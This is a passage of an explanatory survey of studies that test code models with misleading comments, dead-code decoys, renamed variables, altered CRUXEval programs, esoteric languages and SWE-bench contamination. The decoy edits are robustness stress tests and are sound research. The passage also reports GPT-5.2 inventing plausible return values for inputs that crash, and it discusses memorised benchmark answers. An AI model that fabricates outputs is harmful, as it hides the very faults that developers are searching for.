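A careful reviewer would report a problem here, and the comment may well be correct. A model that ignored comments would miss this fault.

The objection is weaker in these experiments because the models received a separate description of what the program should do. If the code meets that description and a comment contradicts it, the comment is wrong and the code is still correct. A reviewer might reasonably read a beginner's program more carefully, but should not reject correct programs more often as a result. According to the paper on the 2025 experiment, traditional fault localisation tools run the program and compare passing and failing tests, so comments and unused code do not affect them. A model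 that replaces such a tool should be equally unaffected by comments and unused code.

Moon and colleagues did not test human judges, so their study doesn't show whether people would do better. They suspect that people would find long random names harder to read and so wouldn't be more lenient towards code that uses them, as the models were, but this is a conjecture based on research into how programmers read names. Human reviewers could well be swayed by the comment about an expert author.

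The effects in the 2025 experiment are still large without the deceptive edits. Reordering functions adds no false information, yet it reduced accuracy by 83%. That is close to the average loss in Java for a single edit, so the doubts about lucky first answers apply here too. Dead code is harder to classify, because an unreachable `x = 5` is neutral but an unreachable function that looks as if it might contain the fault is closer to a decoy.

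Wrong descriptions shifted the code judges' accuracy by 15.3 points on average across all judges and languages, while random names shifted it by only 4.3 points and a single unused function by 3.1. However, the experiment with eight unused functions shows that the effects of neutral material can add up. Random names also remove information that the original names provided, which might justify more doubt about a program but hardly more confidence. The judges date from 2024 and early 2025, so the sizes of these shifts may not apply to current models.

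The edits that Daxerer and colleagues tested had almost no effect on the newest fault finders, with only the restructured conditions having a noticeable one. However, nearly all the edits were neutral. The experiment did not include comments that describe the wrong task or names that suggest the wrong role, so it does not show how well these models would resist deception.

### A stable test that looked flaky

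Deceptive dead code can also mislead FlakyLens, a smaller and more specialised model. FlakyLens is a version of CodeBERT that identifies flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. A test might be flaky because of a race between two parts of a program, or because it doesn't wait long enough for a result. The model reads the code of a Java test and returns either "non-flaky" or one of five causes.

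Hoque and Ahmed (2026), in *NeuroFlake*, describe how dead code changes its answer. A stable test might contain a line like this, which never runs:

```java
if (false) { Thread.sleep(1000); }
```

`Thread.sleep` pauses a program and is common in tests that fail because they wait for a fixed time. A stable test containing an unreachable `Thread.sleep` call was labeled as having that type of flakiness. Another test, which was flaky because of its timing, was labeled "non-flaky" after its variables were given arbitrary names. Earlier research cited by Hoque and Ahmed found that dead code lowered the F1 of FlakyLens by 18.37 points and renaming lowered it by 10.98.

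The larger figure depends on decoys, but the smaller one comes from a mostly neutral edit. Both are less exact than they look. Hoque and Ahmed use FlakeBench, a collection of 8,574 tests, of which only 280 are flaky and 37 of those involve concurrency. The F1 gives every category equal weight, so a few changed answers in a small category can move it by several points.

Hoque and Ahmed trained their own classifier, NeuroFlake, on tests with new variable names and misleading dead code. It then lost only 4 to 7 points on edits that were not in its training data. But this training also lowered its F1 on unedited tests from 69.34% to 64.84%. FlakyLens scored 65.79%, so NeuroFlake beat it on unedited tests only without this training.

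Some of these classifiers' dependence on keywords may be unavoidable. *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026) reports that language models also struggle with this task and concludes, from a manual examination of tests, that a test's code is not enough to recognise certain types of flakiness. The cause may be a side effect in a helper function defined elsewhere, just as a vulnerability can depend on a function's callers.

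## Output prediction that fell when familiar test programs were altered

Unlike a flaky-test classifier, a model that predicts outputs receives all the code it needs: a complete function and one input. It must give the exact value the function returns. Anyone can check the answer by running the code, so nobody needs a language model for this task. But developers do something similar in their heads when they trace a failure, and a model that can't work out what a short function does is unlikely to judge well whether the function is correct.

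In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) altered the programs in a well-known test of whether models can predict a program's output. One model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, scored 99% on the original test and between 75 and 80% on the altered versions.

### A test set of 800 short functions

The test, *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024), consists of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input and the output it produces. To create them, the researchers gave Code Llama, a language model, the name of a standard Python operation on text, lists or dictionaries. They asked it to write a function that uses the operation and to supply five inputs for that function. They generated 102,000 functions this way, removed any that were long, used randomness or relied heavily on arithmetic, and drew 800 from the rest. A good programmer should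 be able to solve each one in about a minute without taking notes.

This is one of their examples:

```python
def f(string):
    string_x = string.rstrip("a")
    string = string_x.rstrip("e")
    return string

assert f("xxxxaaee") == ??
```

The model has to replace the question marks. `rstrip("a")` removes any `a`s at the end of the text, but this text ends in `e`, so the first step changes nothing. The second step removes the two `e`s and leaves `"xxxxaa"`. GPT-4 answered `"xxxx"`, as if the steps had run in the opposite order.

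GPT-4 was the best model in early 2024, predicting 63% of outputs correctly when it answered directly and 81% when it wrote out its reasoning first.

### New inputs, new code and new names

Spiess and colleagues altered the test in three ways. In the first, a program randomly changed the original input but kept its type, so text remained text. It then ran the function to get the correct output. In the example above, a new input might be `"xxeeaa"`, with the correct output `"xx"`. The researchers used 684 of the functions, with ten new inputs for each. They saved inputs that made a function crash for a separate test.

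For the second alteration, they kept the original input and rewrote the code without changing its behaviour. They swapped the two sides of an operation, swapped the branches of an `if` statement, exchanged `for` and `while` loops, or inserted dead code. For the third, they replaced the names in each program with names from 50 popular Python projects, choosing common names more often. The example might become:

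```python
def get(value):
    path = value.rstrip("a")
    value = path.rstrip("e")
    return value
```

These names are familiar but unrelated to the program. The researchers ran the altered programs to confirm that the output had not changed.

They tested 14 models, of which three were commercial: GPT-5.2, the smaller and cheaper GPT-5 Nano, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The table gives the percentage of outputs that these three predicted correctly:

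| Model | Original | New inputs | Rewritten code | New names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1 | 79.6 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8 | 96.6 | 87.9 | 93.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1 | 99.4 | 95.8 | 98.4 |

Chance can't explain the drop in GPT-5.2's score. Gu and colleagues measured the noise in CRUXEval scores and found that having a model answer again typically moved its score by about 0.2 percentage points, and choosing a different set of 800 functions moved it by about 1.5.

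The new inputs weren't much harder in themselves, either. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano did as well on them as on the original inputs. The other 11 models, all open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, scored only 12 to 67% on the original inputs but lost just one point on average on the new ones.

The other two commercial models scored lower on the rewritten code. GPT-5 Nano lost about nine points and Gemini 3 Pro lost between three and four. Both losses were statistically significant.

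Spiess and colleagues also counted the decisions in each run, where a decision is a condition check or the start of another pass through a loop. Averaged over all 14 models, accuracy was 59% for runs with at most one decision and 34% for runs with more than 27. This failure is ordinary, since people lose track of long loops too. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception, as its correct answers tended to involve more decisions than its wrong ones.

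### From 80% of inputs to 56% of programs

If a model understands a function, it should predict the output for any reasonable input. Spiess and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter measure, program-level strict robustness (PSR), which is the share of programs for which the model gets every new input right:

PSR = (1/|P|) Σₚ Πᵢ 1[f(p, xₚ,ᵢ) = yₚ,ᵢ]

Here P is the set of programs, xₚ,ᵢ is the *i*th new input for program p, yₚ,ᵢ is the correct output, and f is the model's prediction. The bracket is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The product of a program's ten brackets is 1 only if all ten predictions are correct, so the sum counts the programs for which the model made no errors.

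Models with the same accuracy can have very different PSR values. On two programs with ten inputs each, a model that gets eight right for each program has an accuracy of 80% and a PSR of 0%. A model that gets ten right for one and six for the other also has an accuracy of 80%, but its PSR is 50%.

GPT-5.2 had an accuracy of 79.6% on the new inputs and a PSR of 56.1%, meaning that it got all ten inputs right for 384 of the 684 programs. For the other 300, it was right on about 53% of inputs. The PSR would have been only about 10% (0.796¹⁰) if the errors had been scattered at random over all inputs, and about 80% if the model had been either entirely right or entirely wrong about each program. The errors were concentrated in fewer than half of the programs, so the result is better than a PSR of 56% may sound. But in those programs, a correct answer for one input was little evidence that the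 model would get the next one right.

GPT-5 Nano had a PSR of 82.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 97.2%. Adding inputs can lower PSR but not raise it, so these values are comparable only with others based on ten inputs per program.

### Inputs that crash the program

Some of the new inputs made a program stop with an exception, Python's term for an error such as reading the fifth element of a list that has three. Others sent it into an endless loop. Spiess and colleagues collected 834 such inputs and used the same prompt as before to ask the three commercial models for the output. An answer counted as correct if it named the right kind of exception, gave the right error message or contained a suitable phrase, such as "infinite" for an endless loop.

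The table shows the results in percent. For the second column, the researchers added an instruction to report any exception and replaced one of the prompt's examples with one in which a program crashes. For the third, they also asked the model to analyse the type of every variable:

| Model | Original prompt | Exceptions mentioned | Exceptions and types mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.8 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
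| GPT-5 Nano | 72.0 | 88.5 | 89.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.6 | 98.2 | 98.9 |

Much of the initial failure comes from the prompt. It tells the model to complete the line with only a plain value, even if the function is incorrect. A model that follows these instructions literally has no way to report a crash. Spiess and colleagues suggest that the models were too compliant and produced a plausible value because the prompt asked for one. A small change to the prompt greatly improved the results, which supports this explanation, since the models could evidently recognise most of the exceptions.

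The failure still matters for debugging, because a developer who asks what a function returns for a certain input may not know that the input crashes it, and so may not mention exceptions. With the original prompt, GPT-5.2 identified only 5% of the type errors, the most common kind of exception, which occur when a program applies an operation to the wrong type of value. A made-up return value would hide the fault the developer is looking for.

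A model that predicts crashes too often can score well on a test that contains only crashing inputs, so Spiess and colleagues also tried the longest prompt on the inputs that do not crash. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same as before or slightly better. GPT-5.2's overall accuracy fell from 81.4% to 76.0%, and it predicted exceptions that don't occur in about 4% of the cases it had previously answered correctly.

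### The one score that stands out

With the longest prompt, GPT-5.2's score fell by 23 points on the original inputs, to 76.2%, but by less than four points on the new ones, to 76.0%, so the gap between the two almost disappeared. The falsely predicted exceptions would explain this only if they were concentrated on the original inputs, and there is no obvious reason why they would be.

GPT-5.2 scored between 75 and 80% on new inputs, rewritten code, renamed code and the original tests with a longer prompt. It reached 99% only when the function, input and prompt all matched the published benchmark. Because it did no better on the unaltered programs once the prompt had changed, the results weaken the idea that new names or different loops confused the model, and the 99% score is the one that needs explaining.

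One possible explanation is that GPT-5.2 had seen the answers during training. Gu and colleagues released CRUXEval in January 2024, and OpenAI's documentation page for GPT-5.2 gives the model's knowledge cutoff as August 2025. A remembered answer would help with the exact published test but not with a new input. However, this explanation is an inference from the scores, and it fits the longer-prompt result poorly. That prompt left the function and the input unchanged, so the memory would have to depend on the exact wording of the instructions and examples around them.

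The other two models could have seen the answers too. OpenAI's page *GPT-5 nano* lists a knowledge cutoff of May 2024 for that model, and Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* lists January 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro. Neither model did noticeably worse on new inputs. They could work out the answers, so they may not have needed to remember them.

The settings probably gave them an advantage here. Spiess and colleagues sent their requests through each company's programming interface with the default settings, because developers often leave these unchanged. All three models can reason before they answer, but the defaults for this differ:

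- GPT-5.2 does no such reasoning by default, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*.
- GPT-5 Nano reasons at a medium level by default, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools*.
- Gemini 3 Pro reasons at a high level by default, according to Google's guide.

The paper doesn't state the reasoning level, but if the defaults applied as documented, GPT-5.2 had to answer immediately, while the other two models could trace the program first. The prompt also required the models to output only the answer, so GPT-5.2 had little opportunity to write out the steps. For GPT-5.2's default setting, OpenAI's guide instead recommends encouraging the model to outline its steps before answering. Writing out the reasoning had raised GPT-4's score on the same test by 18 points.

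This is the simplest explanation for why a small, cheap model beat a flagship. If it is right, 76 to 80% is a believable score for GPT-5.2, but 99% is surprisingly high for a model that answers without working anything out. Remembered answers would explain the gap, and so would an unnoticed difference between runs, such as reasoning being switched on for the original test but not afterward. Nothing in the paper suggests that the runs differed in this way, but such a difference would produce the same pattern of scores, including the drop with the longer prompt, which is hard to explain by memory.

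Spiess and colleagues offer a different explanation for the success of GPT-5 Nano. They suspect that it is a quantised version of GPT-5, meaning that its internal numbers are stored less precisely to save memory. Earlier research suggests that quantisation can have a regularising effect, discouraging a network from fitting its training examples too closely. Spiess and colleagues did not test this hypothesis in their experiment. It might explain why a model remembers less, but not how GPT-5 Nano predicts 97% of new outputs correctly or why Gemini 3 Pro does even better.

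Two more runs would help decide between these explanations. If GPT-5.2 still scores 99% on the original test with reasoning explicitly switched off, a mix-up in the settings becomes unlikely. If it then scores about 80% on new functions made with the CRUXEval recipe, which cannot be in any model's training data, memorization becomes the leading explanation. Until both runs are done, the 99% score is a poor guide to how well GPT-5.2 at its default setting would predict the output of an unfamiliar function.

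### Similar tests and later models

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, reached a harsher conclusion. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on CRUXEval and on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark from 2024. They changed the programs in five ways that preserve their meaning: giving variables random names, swapping the sides of a comparison, swapping the branches of an `if` statement, turning `for` loops into `while` loops, and unrolling loops by moving the last one or two passes out of the loop and writing them separately after it.

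Performance dropped by up to 70%, with the largest losses after unrolling. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 scored nearly perfectly on the original LiveCodeBench programs in an expert evaluation, but they were among the models whose performance dropped the most.

The GPT-5.2 result agrees with Spiess and colleagues' findings, but the Gemini 3 result does not. Differences in the edits may partly explain this. Spiess and colleagues did not unroll loops and used ordinary words as names, while Orvalho and Kwiatkowska used strings such as `eAJMfVcq`. Different benchmarks, prompts and settings could also contribute. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska warn that the newest models may have trained on LiveCodeBench, which would inflate the models' original scores and make the drop look larger.

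One of their examples shows why the starting score matters. They asked Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model, for the result of a short function that contains this loop:

```python
arr = {1}
while len(arr) < n:
```

When `n` is 1, the loop never runs and the function returns 1. The model assumed the loop ran once and answered 3, then corrected itself after the researchers told it the answer was wrong. When they renamed `arr` to `eAJMfVcq`, it failed even after five rounds of feedback. The renaming seems to have made a difference, but the model had already misread the loop with the original name.

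Human experts also examined the explanations for correct answers on LiveCodeBench. For the models trained specifically on code, between 10% and 50% of correct predictions were based on flawed reasoning. The vulnerability detectors similarly sometimes gave a correct verdict for the wrong reason.

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that larger models and more training code will not solve the problem, because the models lack formal rules about what programs mean. Their results for the newest models support this, but Gemini 3 Pro's scores of 96 to 99% on the altered CRUXEval are evidence against it. A model without formal rules can evidently perform quite consistently on short functions, at least for some kinds of changes.

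*Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) reports that the problem also occurs in Java, where output prediction got worse when researchers obfuscated programs from two benchmarks, one of them a translation of CRUXEval. The paper treats a wrong output for an obfuscated program as a sign that the model did not follow the execution. That is fair for a single wrong answer, but a drop in the score could also mean that the model had remembered some of the original answers.

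OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2 several times, and its current developer guide is *Using GPT-6.2*. There appears to be no published test of these later models on the altered CRUXEval. The nearest evidence comes from the fault-finding experiment by Daxerer and colleagues, in which Sol 6.1 and Luna 6 lost very little accuracy on rewritten programs. But those models had to identify a faulty line in a program with a specification, which they might do without working out the program's exact output.

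## Programs unlike the training data

The altered CRUXEval programs were still short, ordinary Python functions. Developers also use code models on programs that differ in kind from the training data, and this can happen in several ways:

- The project or period is new. A model trained on code up to 2025 might have to repair a bug that someone reported in 2026.
- The language is rare. Brainfuck, for instance, has only eight commands, each a single punctuation mark.
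- The library is unfamiliar. The code is plain Python, but it calls a company's own function, such as `ledger.post(entry, mode=2)`, and only the company's documentation explains what `mode=2` does.
- The syntax is familiar but the rules have changed. In a version of Python that counts from one, `"code"[1]` is `"c"` instead of `"o"`.

The vulnerability detectors that did badly on code from real projects were facing the first kind of shift. With a rare language or an unknown library, a model mostly lacks knowledge. Changed rules test something different, because the model has plenty of knowledge but some of it is now wrong.

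### Two functions that trade names

Python programs can reassign the names of built-in functions. Normally `len` returns the length of something and `print` displays it. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, exchanged such names in prompts like this one:

```python
len, print = print, len
def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

After the first line, `len` displays its argument and `print` returns its argument's length, so the function's body must be `len(print(x))`. The usual `print(len(x))` would display `x` and then stop with an error.

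Researchers took 1,000 documented functions from 559 GitHub repositories and added a line above each that swapped the names of two built-in functions. They then compared the probabilities that language models from OpenAI, Meta, Google and Salesforce assigned to two versions of the function body: the original, which was now wrong, and one with the two names exchanged to match the swap. Every model assigned a higher probability to the wrong body for every function.

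Every model chose the wrong body every time, so size could only affect how strongly a model preferred it. Among Meta's OPT models and OpenAI's text-based GPT-3 models, the larger ones preferred it more strongly. Size made little difference for Salesforce's CodeGen, which specialises in code, and Google's FLAN-T5 showed no clear trend. OpenAI's Codex improved with size, but there were only two sizes to compare.

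Comparing probabilities is a slightly unfair test, because these models learn to predict text and `print(len(x))` is far more common. A model might favour it even if it could work out the right answer when asked. The researchers therefore showed chat models both programs and asked which was correct. Two Claude models chose correctly in 10 to 18% of cases, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in fewer than 4%, whereas guessing would have given 50%. Scores so far below chance mean that the models consistently picked the program that looked normal.

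Hardly anyone would swap `len` and `print` in real code, although Miceli-Barone and colleagues point out that popular libraries do redefine built-in functions. The researchers did not test people, who might also miss the swap if they only glanced at the code.

### Python that counts from one

A smaller change to the rules keeps every name the same. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) invented ThonPy, a language identical to Python except that it numbers list elements from one. MATLAB and R also do this, so the convention is not new to language models.

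When asked to work through 113 programs step by step, GPT-4 gave the correct result for 73.5% under Python's rules and 24.8% under ThonPy's. A model that had missed the instruction would also fail, so the researchers added a check with very simple programs, such as looking up one element of a list. GPT-4 passed 90.9% of these under ThonPy's rules. GPT-3.5 passed only 25.9%, which makes its low score on the full programs (10.6%) much harder to interpret.

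Small slips could add up to GPT-4's result, even though it looks as if the model knows the rule but can't keep to it. A loop over a short list can easily contain eleven lookups. If GPT-4 applied the new rule correctly in about 91% of lookups, it would get through all eleven without a mistake only about 35% of the time (0.909¹¹). That alone would reduce 73.5% to about 26%. The experiment can't distinguish such slips from a deeper failure, but a developer would get the wrong answer in either case.

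GPT-4 did better at writing programs. On the 53 problems where an ordinary Python solution would fail under ThonPy's rules, its first attempt was correct 82.5% of the time in Python and 40.5% in ThonPy.

These results are for 2023 models and shouldn't be taken as current failure rates. The task is still in use, for example in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025). Newer tests also supply the rules of a language in formal notation. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) presents one such benchmark and concludes that models rely on their priors rather than the language's semantics.

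*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) describes two changes to a programming language. KeywordSwap reassigns the meanings of familiar operators. If plus and minus swapped meanings, for example, `7 + 2` would be 5. KeywordObf replaces familiar operators and keywords with new symbols that have no previous meaning. A model that fails only under KeywordSwap is relying on the symbols' usual meanings. If it also fails under KeywordObf, it probably has trouble following the written rules at all.

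### The same 80 problems in rare languages

In a rare language nearly everything is new, and here there are detailed figures for models of 2026. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, wrote 80 problems ranging from adding two numbers to classic algorithms. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. The researchers then asked for the same programs in five esoteric languages, which people invented as curiosities. This Brainfuck program reads a character, moves it one place up and displays it, so that `A` becomes `B`:

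```
,+.
```

Befunge-98 programs run in several directions across a grid, Shakespeare programs look like the script of a play, Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Unlambda programs build everything out of functions. GitHub had 684,596 repositories tagged as Python, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck, 86 for Befunge-98 and 11 for Shakespeare.

The models received the language's documentation with each problem. GPT-5.4, at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, solved 2.5% of the problems in Brainfuck, Befunge-98 and Shakespeare and none in the other two. Adding three worked examples raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points across all models. The best result under any of five procedures was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98. Some of these procedures let the model revise its program up to five times after seeing the interpreter's output.

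Unfamiliarity can't explain all of this drop. These languages are designed to be hard, and a person who had used Brainfuck for years would still find sorting a list in it laborious. The scores also don't rise with the number of GitHub repositories, since the models did best in Befunge-98, which has far fewer than Brainfuck.

Three months later, a follow-up using the same problems reached nearly the opposite result. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested agents that could edit files and run programs without limit. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in one session and could submit up to three solutions per problem. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

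The table also includes vendor-reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test in which an agent repairs real bugs in well-known Python projects. All values are percentages:

| Agent's model | SWE-bench Verified | Brainfuck | Average of four rare languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 78.2 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
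| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

GPT-5.4 went from solving almost none of the problems to solving almost all of them, which is the best evidence here that a model can transfer its skills to unfamiliar code. The six agents' scores were within seven points of each other on SWE-bench Verified but spread over 88 points in the rare languages. Anyone choosing between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 by their SWE-bench Verified scores would have seen hardly any difference.

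The strongest agents often succeeded by writing a Python program that generated the Brainfuck code, running that code and correcting the Python. This let them avoid writing the rare language directly. In one case, Opus 4.6 wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-character output passed every test. The Python program could track details that are easy to lose in raw Brainfuck, such as which memory cell held which value.

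GPT-5.4 did about as well writing such generators in JavaScript or Rust as in Python, so any familiar language would do. When Sharma and colleagues prohibited the generators, Opus 4.6 solved 27 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 (36%) instead of 79. That was still far more than GPT-5.4 had solved without an agent's tools. Running programs freely evidently helped a good deal on its own, although the longer session may have helped too.

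Sharma and colleagues use esoteric languages as stand-ins for what companies actually use, such as in-house languages, private configuration files and automatically generated programming interfaces. They did not test these, but one of their experiments comes close to testing an unfamiliar library. They gave weaker agents a small collection of Python helper functions for building generators, based mainly on Opus 4.6's work and containing no solutions. Sonnet 4.6 went from 12 solved Brainfuck problems to 64, GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53, and Haiku 4.5 only from 4 to 7. Written advice describing the same strategy had made almost no difference to any of them. At least two agents could therefore use an unfamiliar library well, though it was small, came with notes and suited the task exactly.

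### Measuring the distance from the training data

A low GitHub count suggests that a language is rare in the training data, but it doesn't measure how far a particular program is from anything the model has seen. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) measured that distance by training their own networks on programs from a set small enough to list completely.

The programs are formulas with one variable, `x`, and up to six operations chosen from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root. About 7 million remain after removing duplicates and formulas with too few valid outputs. The network receives 1,000 input-output pairs and has to write a formula that matches them. For pairs such as (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 6), `x*x + x` would be correct.

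The researchers gave every formula a position on two maps. For the behaviour map, they calculated the formula's outputs for a fixed set of inputs, rescaled them so that only the shape of the curve mattered, and compressed the result to 32 numbers. For the syntax map, they cut the formula's syntax tree into small overlapping pieces and compressed a record of these pieces to 32 numbers. The distance between formulas p and q on either map is the ordinary straight-line distance:

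d(p, q) = ‖φ(p) − φ(q)‖

Here φ(p) is the list of 32 numbers for p. The formulas `x + x - x` and `log(exp(x))` both return `x`, apart from rounding, so they are in practically the same place on the behaviour map, but their different trees separate them on the syntax map.

The researchers then drew a boundary around the centre of each map that enclosed 80% of the formulas. They trained networks only on formulas inside it and tested them on new formulas from both sides. The table gives the percentage that the networks solved:

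| Map | Attempts | Inside the boundary | Outside the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 1 | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| Behaviour | 10 | 35.9 | 36.6 |
| Syntax | 1 | 18.8 | 13.0 |
| Syntax | 10 | 41.6 | 30.5 |

The networks could combine familiar pieces into a formula whose curve was unlike any in training, with no drop in first-attempt successes. When the formula's syntax was also unfamiliar, they had about 30% fewer. Larger networks did better on both familiar and unfamiliar syntax, but they still did worse on unfamiliar syntax.

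Networks trained on formulas chosen for varied behaviour solved 30.5% of test formulas chosen in the same way, but only about 10% of those chosen in other ways. Networks trained on a mix of varied behaviour and varied syntax solved about 19% of all three kinds. When the test formulas were chosen differently from the training formulas, the ones the networks solved were closer on average to a training example than the ones they failed on. Voigt and colleagues interpret this as a kind of fuzzy retrieval, in which the network interpolates between training examples.

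The syntax result could also be explained by formulas far from the centre of the syntax map being harder to write. Training networks on those outer formulas would test this, but the study doesn't include any such networks. The networks it does include are tiny compared with a commercial language model and had to answer without working through intermediate steps, so there is no reason to expect the same 30% figure from GPT-5.4.

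Nobody outside the companies can repeat the experiment on a commercial model, because calculating the distance to the nearest training example requires the training data, which the companies keep secret. Some companies publish a model's weights, but these don't provide the training data. Full programming languages add another difficulty because a Python program, unlike a formula, can run forever or change files, so there is no simple way to place it on a behaviour map. For commercial models, researchers have to rely on indirect signs that a program is new, such as a rare language or a recent date.

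### Bugs that the model may already know

The opposite problem arises when a test program is too familiar. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bug reports from 12 popular Python projects, each with the code as it was before the repair. The reports and repairs had been public for years.

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) gave ten models a project's name and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed to change. The models could not see any code or a list of files. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the issues.

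Knowing a project well isn't cheating. One of the issues reports that `RidgeClassifierCV`, a class in the machine-learning library scikit-learn, rejects an option that it should accept. A developer who uses the library might well guess which file contains that class. The researchers therefore tried other sets of issues, including recent ones from the same projects and some from seven other popular projects, such as NumPy and pandas. The last column of the table leaves out issues whose text contains a file path or an import statement. All values are percentages:

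| Issues | o3 | Average of ten models | Average without such clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76 | 67 | 59 |
| Sample from the rest of SWE-bench | 69 | 64 | 57 |
| Newer issues, same projects | 59 | 50 | 39 |
| Other popular projects | 55 | 50 | 37 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised individual issues and are also biased towards the benchmark's 12 projects. Their numbers support the first claim better than the second. If the models knew these projects especially well, they should do better on the projects' newer issues than on issues from NumPy or pandas, but the averages are practically the same. The models do clearly better only on the benchmark's own issues. Some of that advantage may come from clearer writing, since people checked the issues in SWE-bench Verified by hand, and some newer issues may involve files that didn't exist when the models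 were trained.

In another test, the models received the code leading up to each repaired passage, but not the issue describing the bug, and had to continue the code. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one repaired passage exactly in 31.6% of the tasks, and the other seven models did so in 12 to 21%. Short passages can be easy to guess, so a match doesn't always mean the model memorized the repair. Still, 31.6% is high given that the model had no description of the bug.

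Newer models show similar signs. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), human experts gave a model each issue bit by bit and checked its answers for details they hadn't yet revealed. Every model evaluated produced such details for more than 65% of the issues, and parts of the actual repair or its tests for more than 18%. Some of the file names counted in the larger figure could again be educated guesses.

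In the same paper, GPT-5.4 mini, working as an agent, repaired 46.8% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of 110 bugs from after its release. The newer bugs come from a different collection and could be harder, so memory may not explain the whole difference. Still, a team relying on the SWE-bench Verified score would have greatly overestimated how many of these newer bugs the agent could fix.

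The uncertainty is even greater for private code. Even on newer issues from well-known projects, the models named the right file half the time without seeing any code, because the training data contains so much of those projects' source, documentation and discussions. A model has no such background knowledge of a company's internal payment system, so it has to find out what the functions do and where they are. A test on famous projects measures that ability only in part. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says SWE-bench Verified mainly tests simple bug fixes in a few well-known repositories, and that possible contamination casts doubt on whether its results carry over to closed-source code.

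Simple arithmetic shows how much a familiar benchmark can hide. Suppose a model remembers the repair for a share *m* of the bugs and can fix a share *s* of the others by working them out:

score = m + (1 − m) × s

A model that has memorized none of the repairs and fixes 70% of the bugs scores 70%, the same as a model that has memorized half of the repairs and fixes 40% of the remaining bugs. On private code with equally difficult bugs, where neither could have memorized any repairs, the first would score 70% and the second 40%.

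## Repair agents working on rewritten repositories

When an agent repairs fewer new bugs than old ones, the new bugs may simply be harder. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing agents on the same bugs in the original repository and in rewritten versions that look different but should behave the same.

The agent receives an issue, which reports a bug or a missing feature, and has to edit the code to resolve it. The repair succeeds if the edited code passes two sets of hidden tests, one that failed on the unrepaired code and one that already passed. The issues came from SWE-bench Verified and from SWE-bench Pro, a newer collection of 731 tasks meant to be longer and more realistic.

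### Fourteen changes to a repository

Mahmud and colleagues wrote tools for 14 meaning-preserving changes. Nine rewrite existing code, for instance by renaming a local variable to a synonym, swapping the branches of an `if` statement or putting a double negative in front of a condition. One of these nine splits a condition in two:

```python
if user and user.active:     # before
    admit(user)

if user:                     # after
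    if user.active:
        admit(user)
```

Another unrolls one pass of a `while` loop:

```python
while queue:                 # before
    send(queue.pop())

while queue:                 # after
    send(queue.pop())
    while queue:
        send(queue.pop())
    break
```

The other five changes add code that has no effect, and two of those five plant decoys. Suppose an issue complains that `export_report` leaves out the last row. An agent would probably start by searching the repository for that name, so the tool adds a method with the same name to unrelated classes:

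```python
def export_report(self, *args, **kwargs):
    if False:
        result = None
```

The first kind of decoy is a method that does nothing but has a name taken from the issue, so it turns up in the agent's search. The second kind stores text from the issue, such as an error message, in a variable that the program never reads. A language model picks the names and text from the issue.

Such changes are harder to make safely in a repository than in a short function. Swapping the operands of `a + b` is harmless for numbers, but for text it turns `"ab"` into `"ba"`, and Python code often doesn't declare variable types. The tool therefore tries to infer the types and leaves the code unchanged if it can't.

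### Why passing tests are not a proof

To check the changes, the researchers applied each one separately, wherever it fitted, to three projects: SymPy (symbolic mathematics), sqlfluff (a checker for database queries) and xarray (labelled arrays). They then ran the projects' own test suites, almost 43,000 tests in all, and every test gave the same result as before.

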